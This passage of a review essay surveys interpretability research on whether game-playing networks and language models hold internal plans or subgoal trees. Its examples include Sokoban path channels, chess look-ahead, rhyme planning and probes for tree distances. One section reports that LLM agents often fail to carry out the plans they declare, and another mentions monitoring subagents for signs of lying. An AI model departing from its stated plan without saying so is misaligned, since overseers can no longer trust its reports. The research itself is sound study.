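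Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of this design and tested it on hard levels that weren't built for the experiment. Their probe for box directions was over 90 percent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They also probed for the next box and the next target, which are closer to subgoals. The table shows how well each probe predicted its label (F1, on a scale where 100 is perfect) and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended:

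| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average, % | Best case, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

For box directions, the best case counts an edit as successful if it could send the box in any new direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. The next box was about as easy to decode as the agent's directions, but editing it rarely changed anything. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some edits failed because other squares still contained the old plan. The low scores therefore don't rule out subgoals, but they provide little evidence that the network uses them.

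### How the routes grow

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of the mechanism. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many directly represent a direction of movement, so no probe is needed to read them. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

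They classed 59 channels as path channels. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing 37 of them at random still lowered the rate by 41.3 percent. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the earlier probe. The gain for boxes was smaller, from 82.5 to 86.3 percent. The probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

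The network builds a route in four steps:

1. Weights from the input switch on a few arrows next to the boxes and targets.
2. Weights between neighbouring squares, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen each route. Some extend it forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and weaker ones turn corners.
3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the route, which removes its last few steps and lets another route take over.
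4. Where arrows on the same square disagree, they suppress one another until the strongest is left.

On a board with two equally good routes, both are briefly active in the network. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. In 2024, the group had found no sign that the network held several plans at once and doubted, with low confidence, that it searches. The newer result shows that the network can briefly hold alternatives, as a search tree does, but it holds them as overlapping routes on one board.

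The researchers also used this explanation to change the network's behavior. Strengthening the extension kernels by 40 percent let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board. They could also make the agent take the longer of two routes. The path channels contain no measure of length, and the agent normally takes the shorter route only because its two ends meet first.

The subgoal tree of a Sokoban plan would have "solve the level" at the root, one delivery per box below it, and single pushes at the bottom. These studies found the pushes, joined into chains, but nothing that represents a whole delivery. Distances between activations may not reveal the deliveries either. Suppose box A has to go right, right and down, while box B has to go right and up. In the subgoal tree, A's two pushes to the right are 2 apart, and each is 4 away from B's push to the right. In an idealised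 set of path channels, all three have the same vector, while A's push down has a different one. Distances between these vectors would therefore group the pushes by direction instead of by box. The arrows link each box's pushes by leading from one square to the next, but the vector at a single square doesn't include these links.

### A future move on a chessboard

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters and one activation per square at each layer. It chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within its layers. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not.

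In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activation at h4 should already matter when it chooses the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time.

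At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the attention weight between these squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues modelled a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares, on this head. The probe identified the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on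 a network with random weights.

Other heads link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes that move and blocked their links out of the square where it lands. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases, which suggests that the network also computes what the third move would lead to.

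The plan here is a short chain that links a later move back to the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves. The network gave the two moves roughly equal probability. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. When both lines had the pattern that the layer-12 head responds to, the head linked the moves within each line separately. This is a small piece of a search tree, with one position and two branches.

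Cruz also followed single lines of play further. Information about the seventh move was weak, but it was still easier to decode than it was from a random network. The effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as the explanation. Neither study looked for intermediate aims, such as winning a piece in order to win the game.

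A network can also work out a plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe recovered the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

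Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles whose solutions it had previously lost. Someone who had found the plan in the middle layers and shown that it affected the output would still have predicted the wrong move. An auditor would also need to know what can override a plan in the later layers.

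### Climbing a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses the task most closely related to trees. A transformer received a list of the edges in a 16-node tree, with the root and one leaf as the goal, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. The model had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the full correct path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

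The model works backwards from the goal. If the tree were the tea tree and the goal were "fill kettle", it would choose its first step like this:

1. In the first layer, the model copies each parent to the position of its child. The activation at "fill kettle" then also contains "boil water". The model also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the attention head finds the edge that leads to "fill kettle" and adds its parent, "boil water", to the last position.
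3. In the third layer, the head does the same for "boil water" and adds "make tea".
4. "Make tea" is where the path starts, so the model outputs the node just below it, "boil water".

A linear probe at the position of an edge's child node recovered both ends of the edge with an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test whether the model climbs the tree from the goal, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same ancestor at the height being tested. The model still performed almost perfectly when the goal was up to five steps away.

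Five steps is the limit because only five layers are left for climbing. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needs. A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 of 0.93. Replacing them with partial paths from other trees made little or no difference for goals within five steps but had a significant effect beyond that. (The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, though training used shuffled lists.)

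A mathematical result suggests that such climbing is easy to learn. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to trace paths through trees in either direction, including trees it has not seen, if it writes out each step.

Brinkmann and colleagues established their account with probes and interventions, but did not compare distances or angles with the tree. Their results are strong evidence that the model uses the tree's edges, but don't show whether the tree appears in the geometry. The mechanism does suggest what measuring those distances and angles would show.

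The prompt uses separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child. Suppose the model represents each of these tokens by a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After the first layer, the activation for "fill kettle" is its own child vector plus the parent vector for "boil water". "Switch it on" has the same parent, so the squared distance between the two activations is 2. Any two nodes that aren't siblings are at squared distance 4, even a parent and child such as "boil water" and "fill kettle". Every edge can be decoded perfectly from the activations, but the distances between them show only which nodes have the same parent.

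A better place to look is the last position, where the path builds up. It contains only one path in a single run, so we would have to run the model on the same tree with different goals. For "fill kettle", the last position would contain "fill kettle", "boil water" and "make tea". For "switch it on", only the first would change, giving a squared distance of 2 from the "fill kettle" run. For "fetch cup", the first two would change, giving 4. These squared distances equal the tree distances, because adding up the nodes along a path produces a Pythagorean embedding. For goals at equal depth, the match should hold even if each layer writes in its own set of directions, since shared ancestors would come from the same layer. It could fail for goals at different depths. This test would take little effort in a model whose mechanism is already known.

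Even a positive result would be about a search tree rather than a subgoal tree, because the goal is a leaf and the branches are alternative places to go.

### Looking for goals in Craftax

Thomas Bush, who led the Sokoban probing study, later tried to find where an agent stores its current goal and to replace that goal with another. He describes the attempt in his blog post *Searching for Goals*. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. Craftax is therefore a more natural place than Sokoban to look for goals made of subgoals.

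Bush trained linear probes to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's raw observation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals.

The comparison with the raw observation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the best next goal obvious. The observation alone therefore gives high accuracy and leaves little room for the activations to improve on it, so a goal stored in the activations would be hard to detect with this comparison. A better test would use situations that look the same but call for different goals. The failed steering is stronger evidence, but it rules out only the directions that the probes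 found.

Bush then examined the weights by training copies of the agent further with a changed reward, such as one only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. He transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

It is unclear whether these weights evaluate actions in light of a goal or just strengthen a reflex, such as attacking any cow in view. Bush leans towards reflexes and found no sign of long-term planning behind them. He also found separate sets of weights for particular goals, but no common set that could be used for any goal. The study didn't test whether any of these goals were arranged in a hierarchy.

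### Delta during training

*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2022) measured the shape of an agent's activations without first identifying a plan. A game can branch into many possible futures, so the researchers expected a good agent's activations to be tree-like. They trained an ordinary agent, with no hyperbolic parts, on four video games from the Procgen collection. It practised on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. During training, they computed delta, the deviation from the four-point test, for the activations just before the output, then doubled it and divided it by the activations' diameter.

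The score fell quickly to between 0.22 and 0.28 as the agent made its largest gains. In Fruitbot and Starpilot, the score kept falling and the agent did well on new levels. In Bigfish and Dodgeball, the score rose again while performance on new levels stalled. Cetin and colleagues conclude that good agents encode hierarchical features and that overfitting weakens them.

Four games are few for such a correlation. The scores of 0.22 to 0.28 are also not especially low, since they are 38 to 48 percent of 0.586, the score of a square and the maximum for straight-line distances on this doubled scale. The comparison is between stages of training, and a shuffled control would be needed to show how much of the drop reflects real structure.

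Delta can also fall without branching. Points along a straight line have a delta of 0, because a chain is a tree. The activations that Cetin and colleagues measured feed directly into the agent's estimate of its future reward. If training stretched them along a single direction from bad situations to good ones, delta would fall without any hierarchy. Neighbour joining, or the lengths of the inner branches, could distinguish a line from a branching tree. Even a branching tree would only describe how the agent arranges the situations it meets, which isn't a plan.

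Cetin and colleagues then built agents whose last layers use hyperbolic space. These trained badly at first. After the researchers limited how strongly the earlier layers could amplify their inputs and rescaled the result, the average score on new levels across all 16 Procgen games was 29 percent higher than the ordinary agent's. With only 32 dimensions, it was 36 percent higher. A flat network with the same limit on amplification did not improve, so the hyperbolic layers seem to have helped. As with hyperbolic language models, these results aren't evidence about what ordinary training produces.

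Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* why agents that use hyperbolic geometry are hard to train. In the Poincaré ball, the hyperbolic length of a small step at distance ‖x‖ from the centre is its ordinary length multiplied by 2/(1 − ‖x‖²). This factor is about 10 at a distance of 0.9 and about 1,000 at 0.999. The calculations that update the network contain the square of the same denominator, so points near the rim can cause very large updates. Training is therefore least stable near the rim, where hyperbolic distances are most tree-like.

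Their agent, HYPER++, limits the length of the vectors and describes the same curved space in coordinates where the factor doesn't appear. It also predicts rewards as categories instead of single numbers. On new Procgen levels it earned 52 percent more reward than earlier hyperbolic agents. A flat network could also limit vector lengths and predict categories, so the total gain doesn't measure the effect of curvature alone.

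### Links instead of distances

The plans researchers have located take the form of arrows on a board, links between a few squares, or a path that builds up at one position. None of these studies found a plan in the form of subgoal vectors whose distances match those in a tree. Most didn't measure such distances, so the geometry may be there, but the mechanisms they found don't depend on it.

An attention head can link two activations strongly however far apart they are. It scores a pair of activations a and b as a · Wb, where W is a learned matrix. If W swaps a vector's two coordinates, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 together, although they are at right angles, while (1, 0) scores 0 with itself. A network can therefore connect a subgoal to its parent without placing the two close together. Links can also run only from parent to child, whereas distance is the same in both directions.

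A search by shape could look for trees made of such links. Researchers would record which positions a head or kernel connects strongly, keep the connections whose removal changes behaviour, and check whether each node has one parent and no path leads back to its start. They could do this without labels for the nodes, but they would need a way to tell planning links from the many others in a network. The chess study told them apart by using puzzles whose best moves were already known.

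These networks were also unusually convenient to study. Each has positions that correspond to squares or nodes, so the researchers knew where to look, and they knew from the rules what to look for. The tasks may not require subgoals. A network can extend a Sokoban route one square at a time using local rules, and the path-finding model needs only to climb from child to parent. The lack of a subgoal tree in such networks is therefore weak evidence that agents would also lack one when their tasks are too long to plan one action at a time.

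## Plans and subgoals inside language models

Language models can act as agents on much longer tasks than a Sokoban level, but researchers have so far looked for plans inside them mostly in small, artificial tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on crossing grids with sides of 7 to 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square. It reasoned briefly in words and then chose one move: up, down, left or right.

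### A map and a route

Arghal and colleagues took activations at three marker tokens just before the model began to reason and at three more just after it finished. They trained one probe to recover the map square by square. It takes an activation and a square's coordinates, and predicts whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

With one hidden layer, the probe labelled about 70 percent of squares correctly. It often missed walls, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The model's moves fit the maps decoded by the probe fairly well. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on the decoded map. However, a random move would often be optimal too, because two of the four directions may lead towards the goal.

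A linear probe labelled only 39 percent of squares correctly, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But this probe could not have located the agent even if the model encoded its position linearly. The probe scores each square by adding a term that depends on the activation to a term that depends on the square's coordinates, so the activation cannot change the difference in score between two squares. A fairer test would use two linear probes on the activation alone, one to predict the agent's row and the other to predict its column.

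The plan probe is a small transformer that reads the same three activations and predicts the next ten moves all at once. If it predicted them one by one, it could use its own earlier answers to guess a sensible continuation, and some of the plan would come from the probe. The score is the share of routes on which the first N moves are all correct. These are the results for the best version, with two layers:

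| First N moves | Before reasoning, % | After reasoning, % | Chance (0.25 to the power N), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 7.3 | lower | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5.0 | lower | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.8 | lower | 0.006 |

The chance level is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares. Even when the probe predicts all five moves at once, it uses the same activations for each, so if they encode only the first move, it can repeat that move five times. The fall from 41.5 to 7.3 percent over four more moves is equivalent to getting each additional move right about 65 percent of the time. A probe that decoded only the first move might come close to that if the agent usually kept going in the same direction.

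After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from about 75 to 60 percent, but the next move became much easier to decode. Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, while those from before it were better for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from its surroundings and the longer route towards the next move. However, the change at five moves is based on only about 22 routes, 7.3 percent of a test set of 300. The model may also still have access to the map, since it can use attention to retrieve it from earlier positions.

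Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal on a different square. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers did change it, but that replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those positions, much like giving it the other grid as input. The plan is partly decodable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it in the form the probe recovers.

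Even a perfect probe score would reveal only a sequence of moves, because the training data lists moves in order without grouping them under subgoals or including alternatives that the agent rejected. In another version of the task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time, but Arghal and colleagues studied only its behaviour in that version. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, so an agent may seem to pursue a subgoal that no longer serves its goal.

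### Choosing the last word first

The evidence that language models use plans is better for verse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word, with little forethought.

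When they then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and chose different words to lead up to it. When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the added word ended the line 70 percent of the time.

The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line. This resembles one edge of a subgoal tree, with "rabbit" as the goal and "like" as a step toward it. The plan probe for the grid world could not detect such an edge because it predicts only which moves will follow.

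Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these results into a definition of planning with two conditions:

1. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later.
2. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

Decoding a future word establishes neither condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. Forward planning alone isn't enough. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". But the model would write "is" whichever city was the capital, so "Austin" probably doesn't cause it to write "is".

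Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word, "an", depends on the word that follows it, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that required it.

To examine the mechanism, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a feed-forward block does. In sentences where "an" was correct, setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Amplifying the "accountant" features worked much less well when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned word acts partly through intermediate features that help select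 the article.

The effect of model size is less clear over longer distances. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning. When they steered the models towards a chosen word in prose, they found both forward and backward planning. Both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

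*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares how accurately probes recover the coming rhyme at the line break and at the first position after it. In Gemma-3 models, the line break's accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama was not active at line breaks.

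These results concern single words at most a line ahead. They come from models much smaller than the most capable ones in use, so they may underestimate how far ahead language models can plan.

### Subgoals that last many steps

A subgoal such as boiling water has to persist through several actions. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this persistence in sequence models that predict actions instead of words. The models learned from records of agents that visited coloured places in a particular order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The records contained no goals or rewards.

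A linear probe on the grid model could nevertheless tell which place the agent was heading for, and it became more certain as the agent moved. The researchers then trained a separate controller for each subgoal, which changes an activation in the middle of the model:

new activation = old activation + U · old activation

U is a learned matrix. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in its training data. They could decode the current subgoal up to the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle layers.

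These controllers still needed labels for the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce controllers by itself. It represents each controller by a short code, which it updates at every step:

code = β · new proposal + (1 − β) · previous code

The current controller stays in place when β is near 0, and a new one takes over when β is near 1. Training rewards the metacontroller for predicting the agent's actions and penalises it for the amount of information in its proposals. Nothing in training explicitly encouraged rare switching, but β stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoal.

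If an agent were making tea, a successful metacontroller would keep one code while the agent fills the kettle and switches it on, then change to another when the agent fetches the cup. It would find the boundary between "boil water" and "prepare cup" without labels, which would be useful for an agent with unfamiliar goals. But during this training the metacontroller has access to the whole sequence, including later steps, so it finds these boundaries in completed tasks.

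Because the controllers are trained, they might add subgoals to the model instead of finding ones that are already there. A comparison by Kobayashi and colleagues makes this less likely. Their metacontroller found the subgoals only when they trained it on a fixed model that had already learned to predict actions. When they trained the two together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very start.

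The codes also helped with learning new tasks. Sampling single actions from the trained model would complete one of the harder tasks about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning that chose codes instead of single actions reached a high success rate.

This is stronger evidence for subgoals than any result from Sokoban or chess, but the subgoals form a list. The tasks have only one level between the whole task and single moves, and the metacontroller keeps only one code at a time, so it couldn't show that "fill kettle" belongs to "boil water" while both belong to "make tea". Kobayashi and colleagues also did not compare distances between codes with distances in a tree, or test the method on a language model.

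### Looking for trees in reasoning

Dawes and colleagues looked directly for tree distances in language models as they reason. They showed models a drawing of a small tree and asked for the shortest path between two nodes, or through three nodes in a given order. They then took the activations for the nodes in the model's written answer, reduced them to ten dimensions, and trained one probe to match distances in the tree and another to predict depth.

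On the best model, which has 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason in steps, the distance probe did much better than a shuffled control. It also did better on correct answers than on wrong ones, and worked on deeper trees than those it was trained on. Depth was harder to recover, with a correlation of only 0.37.

The order of nodes in the answer could explain much of the result for distances. The shortest path from "fill kettle" to "fetch cup" runs through "boil water", "make tea" and "prepare cup". Its first and last nodes are four edges apart in the tree and four places apart in the answer. The two distances match for every pair of nodes on a shortest path. A probe that used only position in the answer could therefore get every distance right in the half of the examples that name just two nodes. It would also do worse on wrong answers, where position no longer matches tree distance.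 The shuffled control doesn't rule out this explanation, because shuffling the nodes also breaks the match between tree distance and position.

Paths that double back are a better test. The path from "fill kettle" to "make tea" and then to "switch it on" passes through "boil water" twice. The two mentions are two places apart in the answer but refer to the same node. Dawes and colleagues show examples in which activations for such repeat visits are close together, but they chose these examples for their quality.

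Removing the six directions that the probes found lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which the model's reasoning activations vary most. So the model needs something in the probes' directions, but this could be its place in the path rather than a map of the tree.

On school mathematics problems, Dawes and colleagues had another language model judge which steps of a solution depended on which. The correlation was 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. An older chat model's accuracy fell by 34 points, compared with 6 for random directions. Many of these solutions weren't trees, because a step could depend on several earlier ones.

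*From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, 2026) avoided the problem with word order. It used logic puzzles with known proofs and gave Qwen-3 models one statement from a proof at a time, always directly after the puzzle's facts and rules. Probes ordered the statements by depth and estimated the distances between them much better than in three controls: one without the facts and rules, one with word counts in place of activations, and one with shuffled labels. The probes did better on larger models.

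However, the models were reading steps of a finished proof and did not have to plan one. Zhong and colleagues also defined distance only for pairs in which one statement leads to the other. In the tea tree, "fill kettle" would have a distance to "make tea" but none to "fetch cup". The probe therefore didn't have to represent the distance between two branches, which distinguishes a tree from a chain. When the researchers used the probes to reconstruct the links between statements, the best F1 score was only about 0.5.

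### A curved probe for straight chains

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* had already used a curved probe for parse trees. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a paper at a 2026 workshop, applies the same idea to logical deductions. It compares curved and flat probes on two models built from the same Qwen base, one trained to reason in steps and one an ordinary instruction-following model. The author's blog post, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives the correlations between predicted and true distances at the last layer:

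| Model, 7 billion parameters | Curved probe | Flat probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.967 | 0.488 |
| Ordinary model | 0.967 | 0.955 |

These distances come from chains of one to five deductions, not branching trees. A chain fits into flat space without distortion, so the author argues that the gap must come from the geometry of the reasoning model. But the flat probe scored about 0.97 on the same model up to layer 21 of 28, so any such geometry would have to be specific to the last few layers.

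Another possible explanation is the probes themselves. Moving vectors into the Poincaré ball compresses the longest ones, which could help when lengths vary a lot. In the reasoning model, the variance of the activations' lengths roughly tripled between layer 25 and the last layer. Testing a flat probe that compresses long vectors in the same way would show whether curvature matters. Scores on shuffled labels would also help test this explanation.

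A hyperbolic probe can be useful even if it isn't trained to match a tree. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) describes one trained on a language model's uncertainty about the next token. Where uncertainty is high, the method maps the activation into hyperbolic space, moves it along a shortest path and maps it back. This changes how the model continues. The probe's training includes no information about which reasoning steps depend on which, so successful steering would not be evidence of a reasoning tree.

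### Written plans

The trees in these reasoning studies come from text that the model has read or written. When an agent writes out its plan, the plan is also in the text. Attention can then copy a step such as "boil water" into later activations, so a probe that recovers the step may only be recovering what the agent wrote. The rhyme word is different because it affects the activations before it appears anywhere in the text.

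An agent may also depart from its written plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose a type of plan, write a plan of that type, and then carry out the task one action at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent completed all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

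On household, web-browsing and software tasks, the agents did this in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on model and task. (The paper's abstract gives 22 to 45 percent, but the detailed results include a lower figure for one model on software tasks.) On a second set of web tasks, the range was 42 to 68 percent. The share was lower for longer plans. For one model on the first set of web tasks, it fell from 73 percent for the shortest plans to 6 percent for plans of more than ten steps.

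Part of that decline is arithmetic, since a plan counts as failed if the agent misses one step. An agent that followed each step 90 percent of the time would complete only about 35 percent of ten-step plans. An agent may also have a good reason to leave its plan, for example if it finds that the kettle is already full. Oota and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether an agent that left its written plan was following another one or just reacting to what it found.

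They also tested programs that enforce the plan from outside the model. These raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent on household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software tasks. The best method for software was hierarchical, with a coordinator that divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The subgoal tree is then explicit in the messages between them, and a worker that receives only "boil water" may have no trace of "make tea" in its activations.

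## What a convincing test for a subgoal tree would need

Researchers have located pieces of plans inside networks, but not a subgoal tree. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, makes the most ambitious argument for continuing to look. He wants a mathematical theory that describes an agent as a group of interacting subagents, each made of smaller subagents. A subagent has its own preferences, whereas a subgoal is only a step toward an agent's larger goal. Researchers would then search a network's weights and activations for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts. Once they knew how each subagent behaves, they could monitor the subagents for signs of lying or other unusual activity.

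Ngo compares this to an existing method that looks for a network's beliefs by searching for anything that follows a rule of probability. If a network gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the statement's negation 0.1. He hopes explanations would improve with effort. For example, the highest-level subagents might predict 80 percent of the variance in an agent's choices, and the next level 80 percent of the remaining variance, for a total of 96 percent.

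One objection is that present networks are probably too messy to contain such an orderly structure, even if the theory is right. A reply is that if agents converge on a hierarchy as they become more capable, today's language models should already show traces of it that stand out from noise. The search would then get easier as systems improved, while methods that take a network apart piece by piece would become harder to apply.

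To settle this, the theory would have to predict something specific enough to search for. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, take a first step. They model an agent as a probability distribution that favours the outcomes it makes likely. Subagents P₁, P₂ and so on, with weights β₁, β₂ and so on that add up to 1, combine into

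P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^β₁ · P₂(outcome)^β₂ · …

Behaviour alone can't show which subagents a network contains. Suppose an agent makes tea half the time and coffee the other half. It could consist of two equally weighted subagents that choose tea with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of distinct subagents. They also study a stricter condition, that every subagent must gain by joining. This excludes both splits above, because no combination with only two possible outcomes can benefit all its members. But neither the proof nor the stricter condition requires the subagents to match circuits in a trained network.

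A more modest proposal, called objective detection, defines an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions. If a mouse in a maze has to reach some cheese, the criterion must include the cheese's position. In an early experiment, probes read the cheese's position more accurately from the middle and later layers of a network trained to reach it than from those of a network trained to go to the top-right corner. Probes read the position of a red gem, which was irrelevant to reaching the cheese, no more accurately from the cheese-seeking network than from an untrained one. The method can't yet distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, and someone has to list the candidate objects beforehand. But it suggests that a search for tree shapes should concentrate on activations that influence the choice of action.

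### Why plans are harder than sentences

Plans may lack three things that make parse trees convenient targets for structural probes. Every node of a parse tree is a word with its own activation, all the activations are available at once, and linguists have already drawn the tree.

An agent might work out "prepare cup" only after the kettle is on, and by then it might have discarded "fill kettle". The seven nodes of the tea tree would then never all exist at the same time. A goal can also exist before its parts do. *We do as we construe*, a study of human behaviour, reports evidence that people treat a long task as one unit even when the task doesn't determine its steps or their order.

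Language models may also build up a structure as they write. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles with known proofs and used probes at different points in each answer to reconstruct the links between statements. The reconstructions became more accurate as Qwen3-14B wrote if it reached the right answer, but hardly improved if it reached a wrong one. Probing only at the start would have missed this difference.

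The plan may also be written in the text, in which case a probe would recover only a copy of it. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that turns the request "Check out my todos" into a written list of four subgoals. After reaching the first two, the agent records its progress as 1, 1, 0, 0.

Researchers also need to know the correct tree, and people divide tasks differently. *Everyday robotic action* gives a flat list of four parts of making tea: boiling water, putting a tea bag in the pot, pouring in the water and pouring out the tea. This differs from the tea tree even at the first level. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared a language model's plans with subgoals from human experts on 104 web tasks. The experts' plans were also flat lists, with an average of 3.0 subgoals, while the model's had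 5.5. Only 61 percent of the experts' steps directly matched steps in the model's plans, and the model split another 30 percent into smaller steps. A probe that treated the experts' lists as correct would penalise a network for dividing the task more finely.

### Building the tasks and reading the vectors

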